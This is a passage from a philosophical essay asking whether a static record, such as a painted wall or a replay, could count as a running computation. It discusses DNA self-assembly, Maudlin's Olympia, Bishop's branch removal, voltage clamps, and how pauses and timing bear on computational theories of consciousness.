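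With real molecules, the team found recognisable Sierpinski triangles of 100 to 200 correct tiles under an atomic force microscope. Error rates ranged from about 1% to 10% per tile, roughly ten times what their simulations had predicted. They built the tiles in two different ways, and both produced the pattern.

These crystals can also grow sideways. When a tile attaches by one input and one output, only one kind of tile fits, because XOR determines the missing input. We used the same algebra to fill in the Rule 90 grid by columns. When the crystal grows backward, however, a tile has to attach by its two outputs. If the outputs it meets match, two kinds of tile fit equally well, and if they differ, none does. Rothemund and colleagues describe such growth as having to invent information.

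So the direction that stands for time in the pattern need not be the direction the crystal grew in. It may even be impossible to tell from the finished pattern how it formed. *Emergence of fractal geometries in the evolution of a metabolic enzyme* mentions that people can also make a Sierpinski triangle by repeatedly dividing a triangle, by a random procedure called the chaos game, or by colouring in the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle.

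Woods, Doty and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly*, turned the technique into something like a programmable machine. They designed 355 tiles, and an experimenter selects about 100 of them to make a particular six-bit circuit. The tiles grow into a tube from a seed that carries the input, and each new layer is another step of the computation. To reduce mistakes, the design replaces each tile in the abstract plan with four "proofreading" tiles.

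The team built 21 circuits, including ones that sort bits, count to 63 and recognise multiples of three. A circuit that tests whether the number of 1s is odd gave the right answer for all 64 possible inputs. Overall, they counted 1,419 errors in an estimated 4.6 million attachments, or 0.03%. Nearly four in ten seeds never grew a tube.

To look at the results, the experimenters had to stop the computation. They opened the tubes so they would lie flat, added strands that disabled the tiles still in solution, and attached a protein to the tiles that stand for 1 so those tiles would show up under the microscope. They then photographed a record of the computation, much like the written wall.

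In these pictures, a mistake made while the tube was growing affects the layers after it, but a mistake made after growth stopped does not. In one sorting run, a wrong tile introduced an extra 1 during growth. Later layers sorted it to the top with the other 1s, so the tube ended up with three rows of 1s instead of two. In other cases, the protein failed to attach to a tile after growth had stopped. The tile was a 1 but looks like a 0 in the picture, and the layers after it still follow the pattern for a 1. Woods and colleagues used this difference to tell missing labels from real errors.

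Stopping the growth didn't change the order of the layers. Even while a tube is growing, most of it is already a record. New tiles attach at the end, where they depend on the exposed sticky ends, so the computation takes place along a thin front. The layers deep inside no longer take part in it and are something like writing on a wall.

### What sets time apart

Several proposals say what makes time different from space, and not all of them are compatible with a block universe. The most obvious is that time really passes. Stepney quotes the physicist Lee Smolin, who holds that whatever is real in a moment is a process leading to the next. If he is right, the computer's states are real one at a time, while the patches on the wall all exist together. The block-universe view would then be false, and the defender's argument would start from a false premise.

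The passage of time can't be the whole answer, even for people who believe that time really passes. Time passes for the wall too, and for the row of lamps on a timer. Someone who believes in passage still needs another reason to deny that the lamps are counting, and that reason will also apply to the wall.

The second proposal is that causation runs along time. Switching on a heater at noon warms the room by one o'clock, while a mark at the left end of a wall doesn't cause a mark further right. This difference survives in a block universe as long as we don't think of causes as pushing their effects into existence. We can say that the counter's next state depends on its present one by comparing this block with others that obey the same laws, and no block has to change for the comparison to hold. For example, in a block where the counter is in state 11 when a 0 arrives, its next state is 00.

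Some philosophers think that the difference between cause and effect reflects the point of view of agents, who remember in one direction of time and plan in the other. Baron and Evans discuss this idea sympathetically in *What's So Spatial About Time Anyway?*. Even if this is right, it doesn't support counting the wall as a running computation. An agent's perspective could determine which way a dependence runs, but neighboring patches of the wall don't depend on each other at all.

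A third proposal relies on neither passage nor causation. In *Time is the Simplest (and Strongest) Thing* (2006), Callender suggests that time is the direction in which our best theories let us tell "the strongest, most informative" stories. We can use the laws to infer a great deal about other moments from the state of the world at one moment, but much less about other places from what happens at one place. He developed the idea in his book *What Makes Time Special?* (2017), which Balashov and Weatherall review.

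According to Baron and Evans, the philosopher Bradford Skow argued in 2007 that laws can never govern the world across space, because complete information about one place for all time doesn't settle what happens elsewhere. They reply that one place for all time is far less information than the whole of space at one moment, and that a fair comparison would use a whole plane, followed through all of time. Similarly, one column of the Rule 90 grid isn't enough to continue it sideways, but two are. Baron and Evans's physical example is the electromagnetic field near a perfect conductor, which physicists can calculate as if it developed outwards from the surface.

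Callender's version is harder to get around because he requires more than a prediction. As Baron and Evans explain, he looks for a well-posed Cauchy problem, in which we specify data on a surface and use the laws to work out the rest. The problem is well posed if every choice of data has exactly one solution and small changes in the data make only small changes in the solution. Rule 90 meets the first two conditions, that a solution exists and that it is unique, both downwards and sideways, while Rule 30 meets them only downwards.

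Waves show why the third condition matters. For a vibrating string, the height u at position x and time t satisfies (in suitable units)

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x².

Swapping x and t gives the same equation, so space and time are interchangeable here, and we can work out the string's motion sideways from what happens at one point. A drumhead has a second dimension of space:

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y².

Suppose we know what the drumhead does along the line x = 0 at all times, except for a tiny striped error, ε sin(ky), where a larger k means finer stripes. If we calculate sideways, the error at distance x is ε cosh(kx) sin(ky). At x = 1, it has grown about 11,000 times for k = 10 and about 240 million times for k = 20. The stripes can be as fine as we like, so no degree of accuracy at x = 0 guarantees an accurate result at x = 1. If we calculate forwards in time instead, the same striped error becomes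 ε cos(kt) sin(ky), which never exceeds its initial size.

So in a world with more than one dimension of space, the equation itself treats time differently from space, without any flow or moving present. Weatherall admires this part of the book but thinks Callender considers too narrow a class of equations. It leaves out Einstein's equation for gravity and the usual form of Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism. Some equations that physicists need constrain what can happen at a single moment, and for these, what happens infinitely far away can sometimes determine everything nearer. In such cases, space is the informative direction. Even so, Weatherall expects a wider class of equations to distinguish time from space in much the same way.

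This difference between space and time exists even in a block universe, and it is evidence against the wall being the same computation as a running computer. If we know what the wall looks like today, we can use the laws of physics to predict that it will look much the same tomorrow. But we can't use them to predict the paint on the third patch from the paint on the second unless we also know what the painter was doing.

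### Martians who live eastwards

Callender allows that scientists with different interests might sort the world into different basic kinds of thing and find laws that are most informative in a direction we call spatial. In his example, the scientists are Martians, and he thinks that neither they nor we would be mistaken about which direction is time. Baron and Evans, who imagine these Martians remembering what lies to the west and trying to predict what lies to the east, conclude that the difference between time and space depends on an agent's perspective.

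A Martian who moved through the wall's patches from west to east would meet 00, then 01, then 10, but might find no counter in the paint, even with laws that correctly predict what lies further east. Those laws would also have to work for other walls, including one where the word after "01" is "onions". To predict the third patch, the Martian would start from everything that ever happens in a vertical plane through the second. That might well be enough, because light reflected from the third patch crosses the plane, and so does the painter on the way to paint it. The paint on the second patch would contribute nothing to the prediction.

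It also isn't clear that such laws exist. Baron and Evans argue that we have no grounds for ruling them out, which is a much weaker claim than an example would support. The drumhead example suggests that our own laws would serve the purpose badly.

### A pile of Game of Life boards

An old exchange on an internet mailing list contains a three-dimensional counterpart to the written wall. It uses the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's cellular automaton on a square grid. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A line of three live cells, for example, switches between horizontal and vertical for ever. With a large enough grid, Life can carry out any computation that a computer can.

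One participant suggested playing the game with black disks for live cells and white disks for dead ones, and placing each new generation on top of the last instead of clearing the board. The line of three then becomes a tower of crossed bars. If the game were complicated enough to include a conscious being, would that being have its experiences only while somebody was laying down the disks, or for as long as the pile stood?

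Another participant answered that the finished pile has no experiences, because its layers are not causally connected and no information flows between them. They found it absurd that such layers could be conscious no matter how far apart someone moved them, but admitted that they had not explained why the flow of information should matter.

The answer seems right, but its wording should be more precise. The layers of a pile are causally connected, since each one holds up the layers above it. In one sense, every layer also contains full information about the next, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the next layer from it. But the pile lacks a more specific connection, because the colours in one layer don't affect the colours in the next. They had that effect only while somebody was working out each layer from the one below, as the painter worked out each patch from the last.

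If Life can support a conscious being at all, a functionalist should therefore say that its experiences occur while the pile is being built, just as the DNA tube computed at its growing end. The lower layers, like the finished part of the tube, record earlier stages, and the builder needs only the top layer to continue.

### A pattern with a universe to itself

The defender can still reply by imagining a universe that consists only of an endless Rule 30 grid. Callender's view builds on the philosopher David Lewis's account, on which the laws of nature are whichever summary of everything that exists best combines simplicity with strength. The best summary of this universe would presumably be its top row together with Rule 30. On Callender's view, time would run down the grid because that is the informative direction.

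If that is right, it would be a mistake to call the grid a static picture of a run. Any inhabitants would have the same reasons we do for saying that things happen in their world. The defender's argument from the block universe would then succeed for a whole world, but not for a wall. Anyone who thinks that laws govern events rather than summarise them can resist even this conclusion, because the same grid might exist by coincidence, with nothing making one row follow from another.

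Our wall differs because it is a small part of a universe that already has laws. Those laws explain why the paint sticks to the brick and fades in the sun. Adding "and on this wall, the patches follow the counter's table" would make the summary longer and tell us only about one wall. The pattern also couldn't give the wall a time of its own, because anything that happened on the wall would have to happen in the same time in which the paint dries.

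A working computer can still use order in space to keep its steps distinct. An ordinary counter reuses the same two cells, but an engineer could give each step its own pair of cells and wire each pair to work out the contents of the next, as people do when they unroll a recurrent neural network into layers. The successive states would then appear side by side, as on the wall. The growing DNA tube has this layout too. In such a device, we can identify each step by its position, and the states can all remain in place after the run is over. But if the first pair of cells changes, the last pair will be out of date until the signal has had time to reach it.

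## Recordings, replays and parts that are never used

Unlike a painted wall, a working counter changes over time, and it would have changed differently if its inputs had been different. To find out which of these two properties matters, we need devices that have one without the other.

On the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, the counter goes through the states 00, 01, 10, 00, 01. If somebody saved these five states on a magnetic tape and left it in a drawer, the tape would be little more than a smaller version of the written wall. If they put the tape in a player that controls two lamps, the lamps would show each state in turn. There is now activity, but the tape determines what the lamps show, and their previous state has no effect. If somebody forces the lamps to show 11 instead of the first 01, they still show 10 next.

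We can also start with a real counter and remove parts. Suppose it contains eight small circuits, one for each entry in the transition table. Each circuit detects one combination of state and input and then sets the two cells to the next state. Our run uses only three of the circuits (one of them twice), so anyone who knows the inputs in advance can remove the other five. The stripped counter goes through the run exactly as the full one does. If a combination that needs one of the missing circuits comes up, no circuit responds and the machine stops.

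On Chalmers's definition, the stripped counter doesn't implement the counter, because five of the eight strong conditionals are false of it. That seems right if we are choosing a counter for a turnstile. It is harder to accept if somebody's experience is supposed to depend on whether the machine implements the counter, because the two machines do the same thing during this run.

Programs can also differ in ways that a particular run doesn't reveal. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, compares a program that combines two registers with AND to one that combines them with OR. If both registers hold the same value, the two programs leave the machine in the same state, so only a run that started with unequal values would show the difference. Campero and colleagues grant, following an analogy by the philosopher Colin Klein, that a videotape of a person's life could go through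 the right states without computing anything, "let alone a mind". But this doesn't answer their objection that experience seems to depend only on what a brain actually does.

### Three claims that don't fit together

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses this problem to argue that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. He takes three claims that a believer in such a theory would probably accept and tries to show that they contradict each other.

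The sufficiency claim is that any machine running a certain program on certain starting data has a particular experience, such as a toothache, while it runs. The necessity claim is that nothing has the experience unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation. The supervenience claim is that what someone experiences at a given time depends entirely on physical activity at that time. (One kind of fact supervenes on another if the first can't differ without a difference in the second.) Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity must therefore have the same experiences, if any.

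A computational theory of consciousness says that running the right computation is sufficient for having an experience, so its defenders can't give up that claim. They can deny that computation is necessary more easily than Maudlin allows, because sufficiency doesn't imply necessity. But if a machine had a toothache without computing anything, some other feature of the machine would have to explain the toothache, and Maudlin's machine has no promising candidate.

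Maudlin argues for supervenience on the grounds that experiences happen at particular times. Sam has a toothache at 12:05, and stimulating the right part of Sam's brain at 12:05 can cause a pain then. Campero and colleagues mention Klein's remark that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. It would be odd if a drug could anaesthetise someone by blocking only mechanisms that were going to stay idle anyway. Maudlin also needs only part of supervenience, the modest claim that an object can't give a system an experience or take one away if it never affects the system.

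### Olympia

Maudlin then asks how little a machine could do while still running the toothache program. He starts with an ordinary machine called Klara, which he imagines as a clockwork Turing machine that can be as complicated as we like. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty.

Next, he finds out which trough Klara uses at each step of the toothache run and rearranges the troughs so that Klara would visit them from left to right. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts a second one at the later position and joins the two with a pipe so that they fill and empty together. A simple arm that travels along the row can now replace Klara. The arm fills troughs with a hose and opens drains by knocking against rods, leaving each trough as Klara would have left it.

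The arm makes all the right changes in the right order, but it would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it works like a tape player. Maudlin accepts that, for all he knows, something made of water and hoses could have a toothache. But he argues that the arm isn't processing any information, so a computational theory has to say that it feels nothing.

To restore the missing counterfactuals, he puts a float in each trough and fixes it at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the float as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is; otherwise, it moves and pulls a chain. The chain is attached to a block of wood that keeps a complete copy of Klara stopped at this step of the calculation by jamming its gears. When the chain pulls out the block, the arm stops and that copy of Klara carries on from there.

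Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. Olympia responds as Klara would, whatever is in the troughs, so by the usual standard it is running the toothache program. We can do the same for our counter by giving the tape player four spare counters and a sensor. Before each step, the sensor compares the lamps and the input with the record. If they differ, a spare counter copies the state the lamps show and takes over. So if the second input is 1 instead of 0, the lamps go back to 00, as they should.

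When Olympia runs on the expected data, none of the spare machinery moves. The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has a toothache during this run. The supervenience claim implies that the toothache depends only on the active parts, which are the arm and perhaps the floats, although they stay still. But the arm would move in the same way if all the copies of Klara were gone, so it would have a toothache by itself. That contradicts the necessity claim, because the arm doesn't do any real computation.

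Removing that much machinery is a drastic change, so Maudlin also describes two very small ones. Suppose somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare Klara without touching them. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would hit the metal and jam. Olympia therefore no longer has the right counterfactuals, and the toothache should be gone, although the metal hasn't touched anything. Or suppose the chains slowly rust while Olympia repeats the same run. Eventually they would snap if a float pulled them, and from then on there should be no toothache, although nothing has moved differently.

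Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the objection that the physical activity differs in these cases because the counterfactuals do. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though a harder push would now send it somewhere else. He makes the same point about a brain. Suppose researchers record every neuron during two episodes and find the same firing, but between the episodes somebody cut a connection that played no part in either. A computational theory would have to leave open whether the patient was conscious the second time.

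A functionalist could abandon the supervenience claim, but that would make it harder to use a popular argument for conscious machines. In that argument, we imagine replacing neurons one by one with silicon parts that pass on the same signals. It seems not to matter what carries the signals, and Maudlin thinks this is because we assume that experience depends on the pattern of activity. A functionalist who accepts that an untouched piece of metal can remove a toothache can't easily rely on that assumption.

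### Removing the branches one at a time

Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, reaches a similar conclusion in small steps. He imagines a robot that is supposedly conscious of a bright red square. Its program contains many choices of the form "if the input is this, go to state B, otherwise go to state C". Since we know what the input will be, we can replace each choice with an unconditional step to the state the robot enters next.

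For our counter, this goes quickly. In state 01, the counter goes to 10 on input 0 and to 00 on input 1, but in this run the input there is 0, so we replace the choice with a plain step from 01 to 10. The choice at 10 becomes a plain step to 00, and the choice at 00 becomes a plain step to 01. Nothing ever enters 11, so that can go as well. The result ignores its inputs and cycles through 00, 01 and 10, which makes it a counter modulo 3. (In a run where the same state met different inputs, we would first have to unroll the loop into a chain with a separate copy of the state for each visit.)

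Suppose the original robot sees red and the fully simplified one experiences nothing. Then the red either fades as the replacements go on or vanishes at one particular replacement. Bishop finds both implausible, because the robot's experience would change when we remove a branch it was never going to take. He concludes that counterfactuals "cannot count".

Bishop then uses Putnam's construction to argue that if only the sequence of states matters, a cup of tea that goes through enough different states has the same experience as the robot under some mapping, and so does everything else. Bishop considers this absurd and therefore rejects the idea that a program can be conscious. Klein notes in *Computation, Consciousness, and "Computation and Consciousness"* (2018) that Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on the idea that everything computes everything.

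One objection to Bishop is that the simplification relies on hindsight, because we have to know the inputs. He answers by running the same robot twice from the same starting state with the same inputs. Before the second run we know all the inputs, but that can't affect what the robot experiences, since it goes through the same states as before.

That answer seems right, but Bishop's replacements remove more than he says. The circuit for state 01 and input 0 fires only after detecting both, while its replacement fires on 01 alone. The replacement removes a branch that the run never takes, but it also removes the input's influence on the next state, which was at work during the run. A machine that makes a choice has to check its input even if the input is as expected. Removing the five idle circuits leaves all of these checks in place.

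The simplified robot is also very different from a cup of tea. In the counter modulo 3, each state still produces the next, and if somebody changes 01 to 10, the next state is 00. Putnam's construction does not require the tea to behave this way. So we can accept that unused branches make no difference to experience without accepting that only the order of the states matters.

Bishop could get closer to a replay by replacing the machine part by part. The counter's left cell normally depends on the right cell. We could instead make the left cell follow the fixed sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the right cell follow 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Together they would still show the correct states, but neither would affect the other, as if the tape player had a separate tape for each lamp.

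### A clamp that does nothing

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, base a version of the argument on a standard laboratory technique. (Aru also co-wrote the survey that contains the footnote about the wall.) In a 2022 thought experiment, they had imagined recording every neuron in a brain during an experience and playing the recording back into the same neurons. If the activity alone caused the experience, it seemed that the neurons could be disconnected and scattered and still produce it.

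The philosopher Arnold Zuboff had told a similar story in *The Mind's I*, with a cartridge attached to each neuron to set it off at the right moment. Maudlin points out that someone who holds a computational theory needn't accept that such scattered neurons have experiences. Once the cartridges are in place, neuron B fires regardless of what neuron A does, so the neurons no longer run the same program.

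In their 2025 paper, Gidon and colleagues rule out this reply by leaving the connections between the neurons in place. They simulated a "brain" with two input nodes and five neurons, each receiving signals from three of the others. Green light turns on both nodes and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on at most one node, and only one neuron fires. They recorded every neuron's voltage under green light and used the recording as the target for a simulated voltage clamp, a device that injects current whenever a neuron's voltage differs from its target.

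The clamp was set to the green recording. With no light, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When the simulated subject saw red light, the clamp supplied only the current that the second node would have provided. When the subject saw green light, the clamp injected nothing, because every neuron's activity already matched the recording.

In this last case, the neurons affect one another just as they would with the clamp switched off. But the network can no longer respond to red light as it used to, because the clamp would force it back to the green pattern. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". If the network's experience of green depends on the computation, and the computation depends on what would happen under other lights, then switching on the clamp changes the experience even though the clamp does nothing.

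Gidon and colleagues compare the clamp with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment about moral responsibility. Jones decides to commit an immoral act, and a device in his brain will force him to do it if he changes his mind. He commits the act without changing his mind, so the device never acts. Frankfurt held that Jones is still responsible. Gidon and colleagues ask whether a functionalist can agree, if an idle clamp might have removed Jones's consciousness.

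The simulation shows what a clamp does to five model neurons, but not whether anything feels the difference. Gidon and colleagues say that readers can substitute a bigger network. Living neurons are a separate problem because they are noisy. Gidon and colleagues say that a replay in living tissue would cancel the current noise and put back the recorded noise, so the clamp would act constantly. The clamp would therefore have nothing to do only if the system could repeat a run exactly, as a digital computer can. A computational theory has to apply to digital computers.

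### Do idle parts matter?

A functionalist can accept that parts that are never used make a difference to consciousness. Mallah does so for Olympia in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*. He argues that if-then relationships and feedback loops seem to be the sort of thing that would matter for consciousness, and that they can depend on parts that don't move. Those parts are still doing something, because they obey the laws of motion even when the forces on them cancel out.

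A blocked gear has dispositions, and nobody in the debate denies that. Maudlin denies that these dispositions could affect a toothache, and the balance of forces on the gear doesn't help to show that they could.

Mallah has a better reply to devices like the clamp. He describes a computer in a "straightjacket", with a monitor that would correct it if it ever left a prescribed sequence but never has to. He suggests leaving the monitor out of the system and treating its actions as inputs, which in this run are always "no change". The computer itself is unchanged, and given those inputs it would respond correctly in every state, so it is still computing in the ordinary way. We can say the same of the five neurons.

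This reply doesn't work for Olympia. If we treat the copies of Klara as a constant input and leave them out, only the arm remains, and it isn't computing anything of interest.

Mallah also allows that a machine with some wrong counterfactuals can be "closely related" enough to one with the right ones to have the same experience. One of his examples is a computation that proceeds normally on some inputs and halts on others, as our stripped counter does. But he warns that this has limits. Suppose a row of switches happens to show the right answer to a calculation, and that if the question had been different, Bob would have come by and set the switches correctly. Bob isn't in fact coming, and the switches compute nothing. Mallah gives clear examples on both sides but no general rule for telling them apart.

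Mallah also requires something like Chalmers's strong conditionals. A replay doesn't meet this requirement, because the tape player doesn't respond to what the lamps show. The writing on the wall is a set of inert bits, and Mallah says that without some such requirement, any set of inert bits could count as the output of a calculation.

Mallah replies to Bishop that experience could fade without the person noticing. He imagines removing parts of a brain one at a time and sending the rest exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. What remains behaves as before, even when only a few cells are left. Those cells can't have the whole original experience, so it must have shrunk along the way, and at no point could the person have noticed. By the same reasoning, if behaviour doesn't change when neurons are replaced with silicon parts, that doesn't show that the experience has stayed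 the same. Mallah therefore gives up a popular argument for functionalism.

This works well against replacing parts with fixed recordings, because each replaced part had been doing something. It works less well against removing the five idle circuits. They were doing nothing, so it is still hard to see why removing them should make anything fade.

Standish describes a more ambitious reply. If every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of a multiverse, the spare Klaras move in some other branches, so they aren't physically inert. But this makes a toothache here depend on what machinery does in a branch that can't affect it. It seems easier to accept that the metal between the gears matters.

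### How many inputs does a machine have to handle?

Klein (2008) tries to keep both the computation and the dependence on activity. He argues in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* that computing consists entirely of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so a machine needn't have any structure it doesn't use. The machine can implement a program running on some inputs without being able to run the program on all of them. The stripped counter would then implement the counter running on 0, 0, 1, 0, and an experience that depended on this run would survive the loss of the five circuits.

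The philosopher Gary Bartlett argued in 2012 that this doesn't save computational theories of experience, and that they face a problem either way. If a system can compute without being able to respond properly to other inputs, rocks and buckets of water may compute too, but if it needs that ability, experience depends on more than activity. Our example shows the difficulty for Klein's proposal, because if handling one series of inputs is enough, the tape player seems to handle that series as well as the stripped counter does.

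A defender of Klein could reply that the stripped counter and the player exercise different dispositions. In the stripped counter, a circuit responds to 01 and the input by setting the cells to 10. In the player, the lamps respond to the tape, so the change from 01 to 10 looks the same but doesn't depend on the 01. This reply seems good to me, but it appeals to what each state depended on during the run, not just to how many inputs the machine can handle.

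Klein later took a different approach to Olympia in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015). An O-machine, an idea of Alan Turing's, can get certain answers from an "oracle" without working them out. Klein argues that a machine that merely reproduces a prepared series of changes is an O-machine, even if it would act like a Turing machine in other circumstances. On this view, Olympia does compute, but its basic operations differ from Klara's, and conclusions about it needn't apply to Turing machines. Hardcastle also defends computational theories in *Conscious Computations*, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations.

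Kanai and Ma give a reason to agree that Klara and Olympia are different. They once defined a system's functional states by how the whole system would respond to every possible series of inputs. They now think this is incomplete, because it makes a large enough lookup table equivalent to any system with the same responses. They also consider what would happen if somebody interfered with the system's internal mechanisms. By that standard, always giving the right answer isn't enough to make Klara and Olympia equivalent. Jamming the gears that work out Klara's next move would change that move, while jamming the same gears in a spare copy wouldn't affect the arm.

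### From the player back to the drawer

Suppose instead that counterfactuals don't matter, and that the tape player would have the experience if the original machine did. Then it is hard to explain why the tape has to be playing.

The forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* describes a thought experiment in four stages. First, a computer simulates a person and their surroundings as a cellular automaton, working out each frame from the last. It then replays the saved frames by loading them into memory one after another. In the third stage, the frames stay on a hard disk without being loaded. In the fourth, each frame is on its own disk, and the disks are moved to different galaxies. The post's author tentatively accepts that the person is conscious during the replay, but finds this hard to believe once the frames are only stored on the disk, and can't say exactly what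 has changed.

When the computer switches from calculating frames to loading them, each frame stops depending on the one before, and when it stops loading them, the activity ends too. Moving the disks apart takes nothing further away, because the frames already had no effect on each other. So anyone who accepts the case of the single disk has little reason to reject the case of disks spread across galaxies.

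Another forum post, *The conscious tape*, argues that a static record would be conscious if consciousness is what a computation produces. Only the output would then matter, and a machine can always write its output on a tape. If consciousness is instead the process of computing, the method matters. The post's author thinks this view is no longer computational, because a computational analysis doesn't distinguish between two methods that produce the same result. The author rejects both options and doesn't find another.

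Computer scientists distinguish between methods that produce the same results, such as bubble sort and merge sort. A functionalist can also distinguish computations by their process, not only by their results.

The argument for the tape also relies on a very generous standard, which treats two things as equivalent if they contain the same information, so that someone could translate each into the other. For anyone with the counter's transition table, the note "start at 00, then 0, 0, 1, 0" contains the same information as the full trace with its inputs. By this standard, if the trace were conscious, the note would be too, before anyone had run anything. One commenter on the post makes a similar point by asking whether counting upwards would be enough to run a machine that takes no input, since its starting state and the number N determine its state after N steps.

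Other commenters discuss whether the trace itself could be conscious. One thinks a tape with only the final answer contains too little to be conscious, but is comfortable calling a tape with the whole history conscious. Another replies that a history of consciousness isn't consciousness, though a machine that replayed the tape would reproduce the consciousness. The second position is consistent, but it needs a reason why playing the tape makes the difference.

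### What a demand for activity costs

People who dismiss counterfactuals usually do so because they accept the supervenience claim, that experience depends on physical activity. That claim already excludes the wall, because there is no relevant activity on a wall or in a drawer. Maudlin's rules for his own machine also require changes of state to be physical activities. Under those rules, a rock on a table doesn't change state merely because 12:00 to 12:01 is counted as one state and 12:01 to 12:02 as another.

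The wall therefore fails on either view. If counterfactuals matter, it fails because changing an earlier patch or an input would not have changed any other patch. This requirement also excludes the stripped counter, even though it does exactly what the full one does. If only activity matters, the wall fails because it has none, but the tape player and a row of lamps on a timer both pass.

Bruno Marchal's "movie graph" argument, which Standish describes, challenges the requirement that a computation involve physical activity. A camera films a network of artificial neurons that signal to each other with light. Someone then cuts the connections and projects the film back onto the network, so that the light triggers each neuron at the right time. The network now seems to contribute nothing, so Marchal removes it. The projector's lamp has no effect on the film, so he switches it off, which leaves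 a strip of film moving through a dark projector. But motion is relative, so a still film with an observer moving past it should work just as well. By that reasoning, a person walking along the written wall would be enough to make it a running computation.

Someone who thinks activity matters should object as soon as Marchal removes the network. Until then the neurons were firing, even if the film triggered them. Afterwards there is no firing. Moving the film is a different activity and doesn't restore the firing, just as walking past a wall doesn't make anything happen in the paint.

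That still leaves the tape player. To exclude it without bringing back the idle machinery, we can ask how the active parts depend on each other. Suppose somebody changes the second state of each device from 01 to 11, with input 0 to follow. We can let every part respond, or we can hold any part that was idle at that step in its idle condition:

| Device | Next state if every part may respond | Next state if idle parts stay idle |
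|---|---|---|
| Full counter | 00 | None, the machine stops |
| Stripped counter | None, the machine stops | None, the machine stops |
| Full counter with an idle clamp | 10 | None, the machine stops |
| Tape player with spare counters | 00 | 10 |
| Tape player alone | 10 | 10 |
| Written wall | 10 | 10 |

Adding or removing idle parts changes the results in the middle column, which is what Maudlin objected to, but not those in the last column. In the first three devices, the 10 no longer appears when we change the 01, so it must have depended on the 01. In the other three, the 10 appears regardless. If experience depends on this kind of connection between active parts, a piece of metal between idle gears or a clamp that does nothing can't remove experience, and the player and the wall have none.

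Functionalists who answer the argument this way can no longer say that any machine with the right transition table will have the experience, because Olympia has the right response to every input. They have to say that how the machine gets from one state to the next matters too. Maudlin similarly thinks that the physical activity itself has to support the counterfactual relations directly, though computational structure may still be necessary for a mind.

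It can also be hard to say which parts are idle. When the counter goes from 00 to 01, its left cell stays at 0, but the circuit that fires has to detect that 0, so the cell is part of what happens. Being idle therefore has to mean something like having no effect on this step, rather than just staying the same. Olympia's floats are a difficult case under this definition. A float that stays still because the water in the trough is at the right level has, in a sense, detected that level, and the arm carries on because the float didn't move.

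## Pauses, speed, scrambled order and deadlines

The counter's transition table doesn't specify how long a step takes, and neither does a Turing machine's. The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and it would still be the same computation.

Campero and colleagues thought timing mattered more than that and helped distinguish the algorithm on the wall from the running computer. But a machine's timing can change in several ways, and only some of them change the computation. The machine can pause between steps, take longer over each step, carry out the steps in a different order, or get out of step with events around it.

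### A thousand-year pause

Suppose the counter has reached 10 when somebody switches off its clock, the part whose pulses trigger each step. The two cells hold their voltages for 1,000 years. Then somebody switches the clock on again, a 0 arrives, and the counter goes to 11. The pause doesn't change the trace, and if we count steps by clock pulses, all eight entries in the table are still true of the machine.

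The counter doesn't move during those 1,000 years, but it differs from the written wall. If somebody changes its left cell during the pause, so that it holds 00, then once the clock restarts, the next 0 takes it to 01 instead of 11. Repainting one patch of the wall never affects the next patch.

A wall could also store the counter's state during a pause. Suppose somebody paints "10" on a wall and scraps the machine, and 1,000 years later somebody else builds a new counter and sets its cells to match the paint. Changing the mark in the meantime would change what the new counter does, so that patch of wall has become part of the machine's memory. The rest of the wall has not, and the builders could paint over all the earlier states without affecting anything. No counter is running during the pause, whether or not anyone later builds the new one.

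So a pause doesn't change which computation a machine carries out, but it does raise the question of what happens during the pause to a mind that depends on the computation. In *Consciousness in transitions*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2017) asks when a computer would be conscious if computing were what made it conscious. A processor does a burst of work at each clock pulse, then holds a constant state until the next one. Pruss imagines cooling the processor almost to absolute zero while it holds a state. The cold wouldn't disturb the state, but it seems implausible that a frozen computer would still be conscious. Since a frozen processor is doing much the same as one waiting for a pulse, he concludes that the consciousness would have to occur in the transitions between states.

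Freezing would disturb the clock, but Pruss doesn't consider the clock part of the conscious system. A person could supply the clock's pulses by tapping a telegraph key, and that surely wouldn't make the person's hand part of the computer's mind.

Seth points out that computers spend a lot of energy keeping 1s as 1s and 0s as 0s, even when they are only holding a state. But that energy prevents change and doesn't add a step to the computation, so Pruss's conclusion still seems to hold. A functionalist who accepts it can say that a mind paused for 1,000 years experiences nothing in that time. Without outside evidence such as a calendar, the mind wouldn't notice the gap afterwards either, because it would resume from exactly the state in which it stopped. The algorithm written on the wall differs from a paused mind because it never makes a transition from one state to another.

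### The same life at different speeds

Lowering a processor's clock rate mostly lengthens the waits between steps, while building it from slower parts lengthens the steps themselves. The counter still goes from 00 to 01 to 10 either way, so by Turing's standard the computation hasn't changed. But an experience that depended on the computation might have changed, at least in how much it mattered.

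In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Andreas Mogensen imagines a woman called Simone whose nervous system contains tiny probes that record all its activity from her birth to her death. Engineers use the recordings to build a digital simulation of her brain, which they run several times at different speeds, with one run finishing in less than an hour and another taking decades. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that each run produces a person who has all of Simone's experiences.

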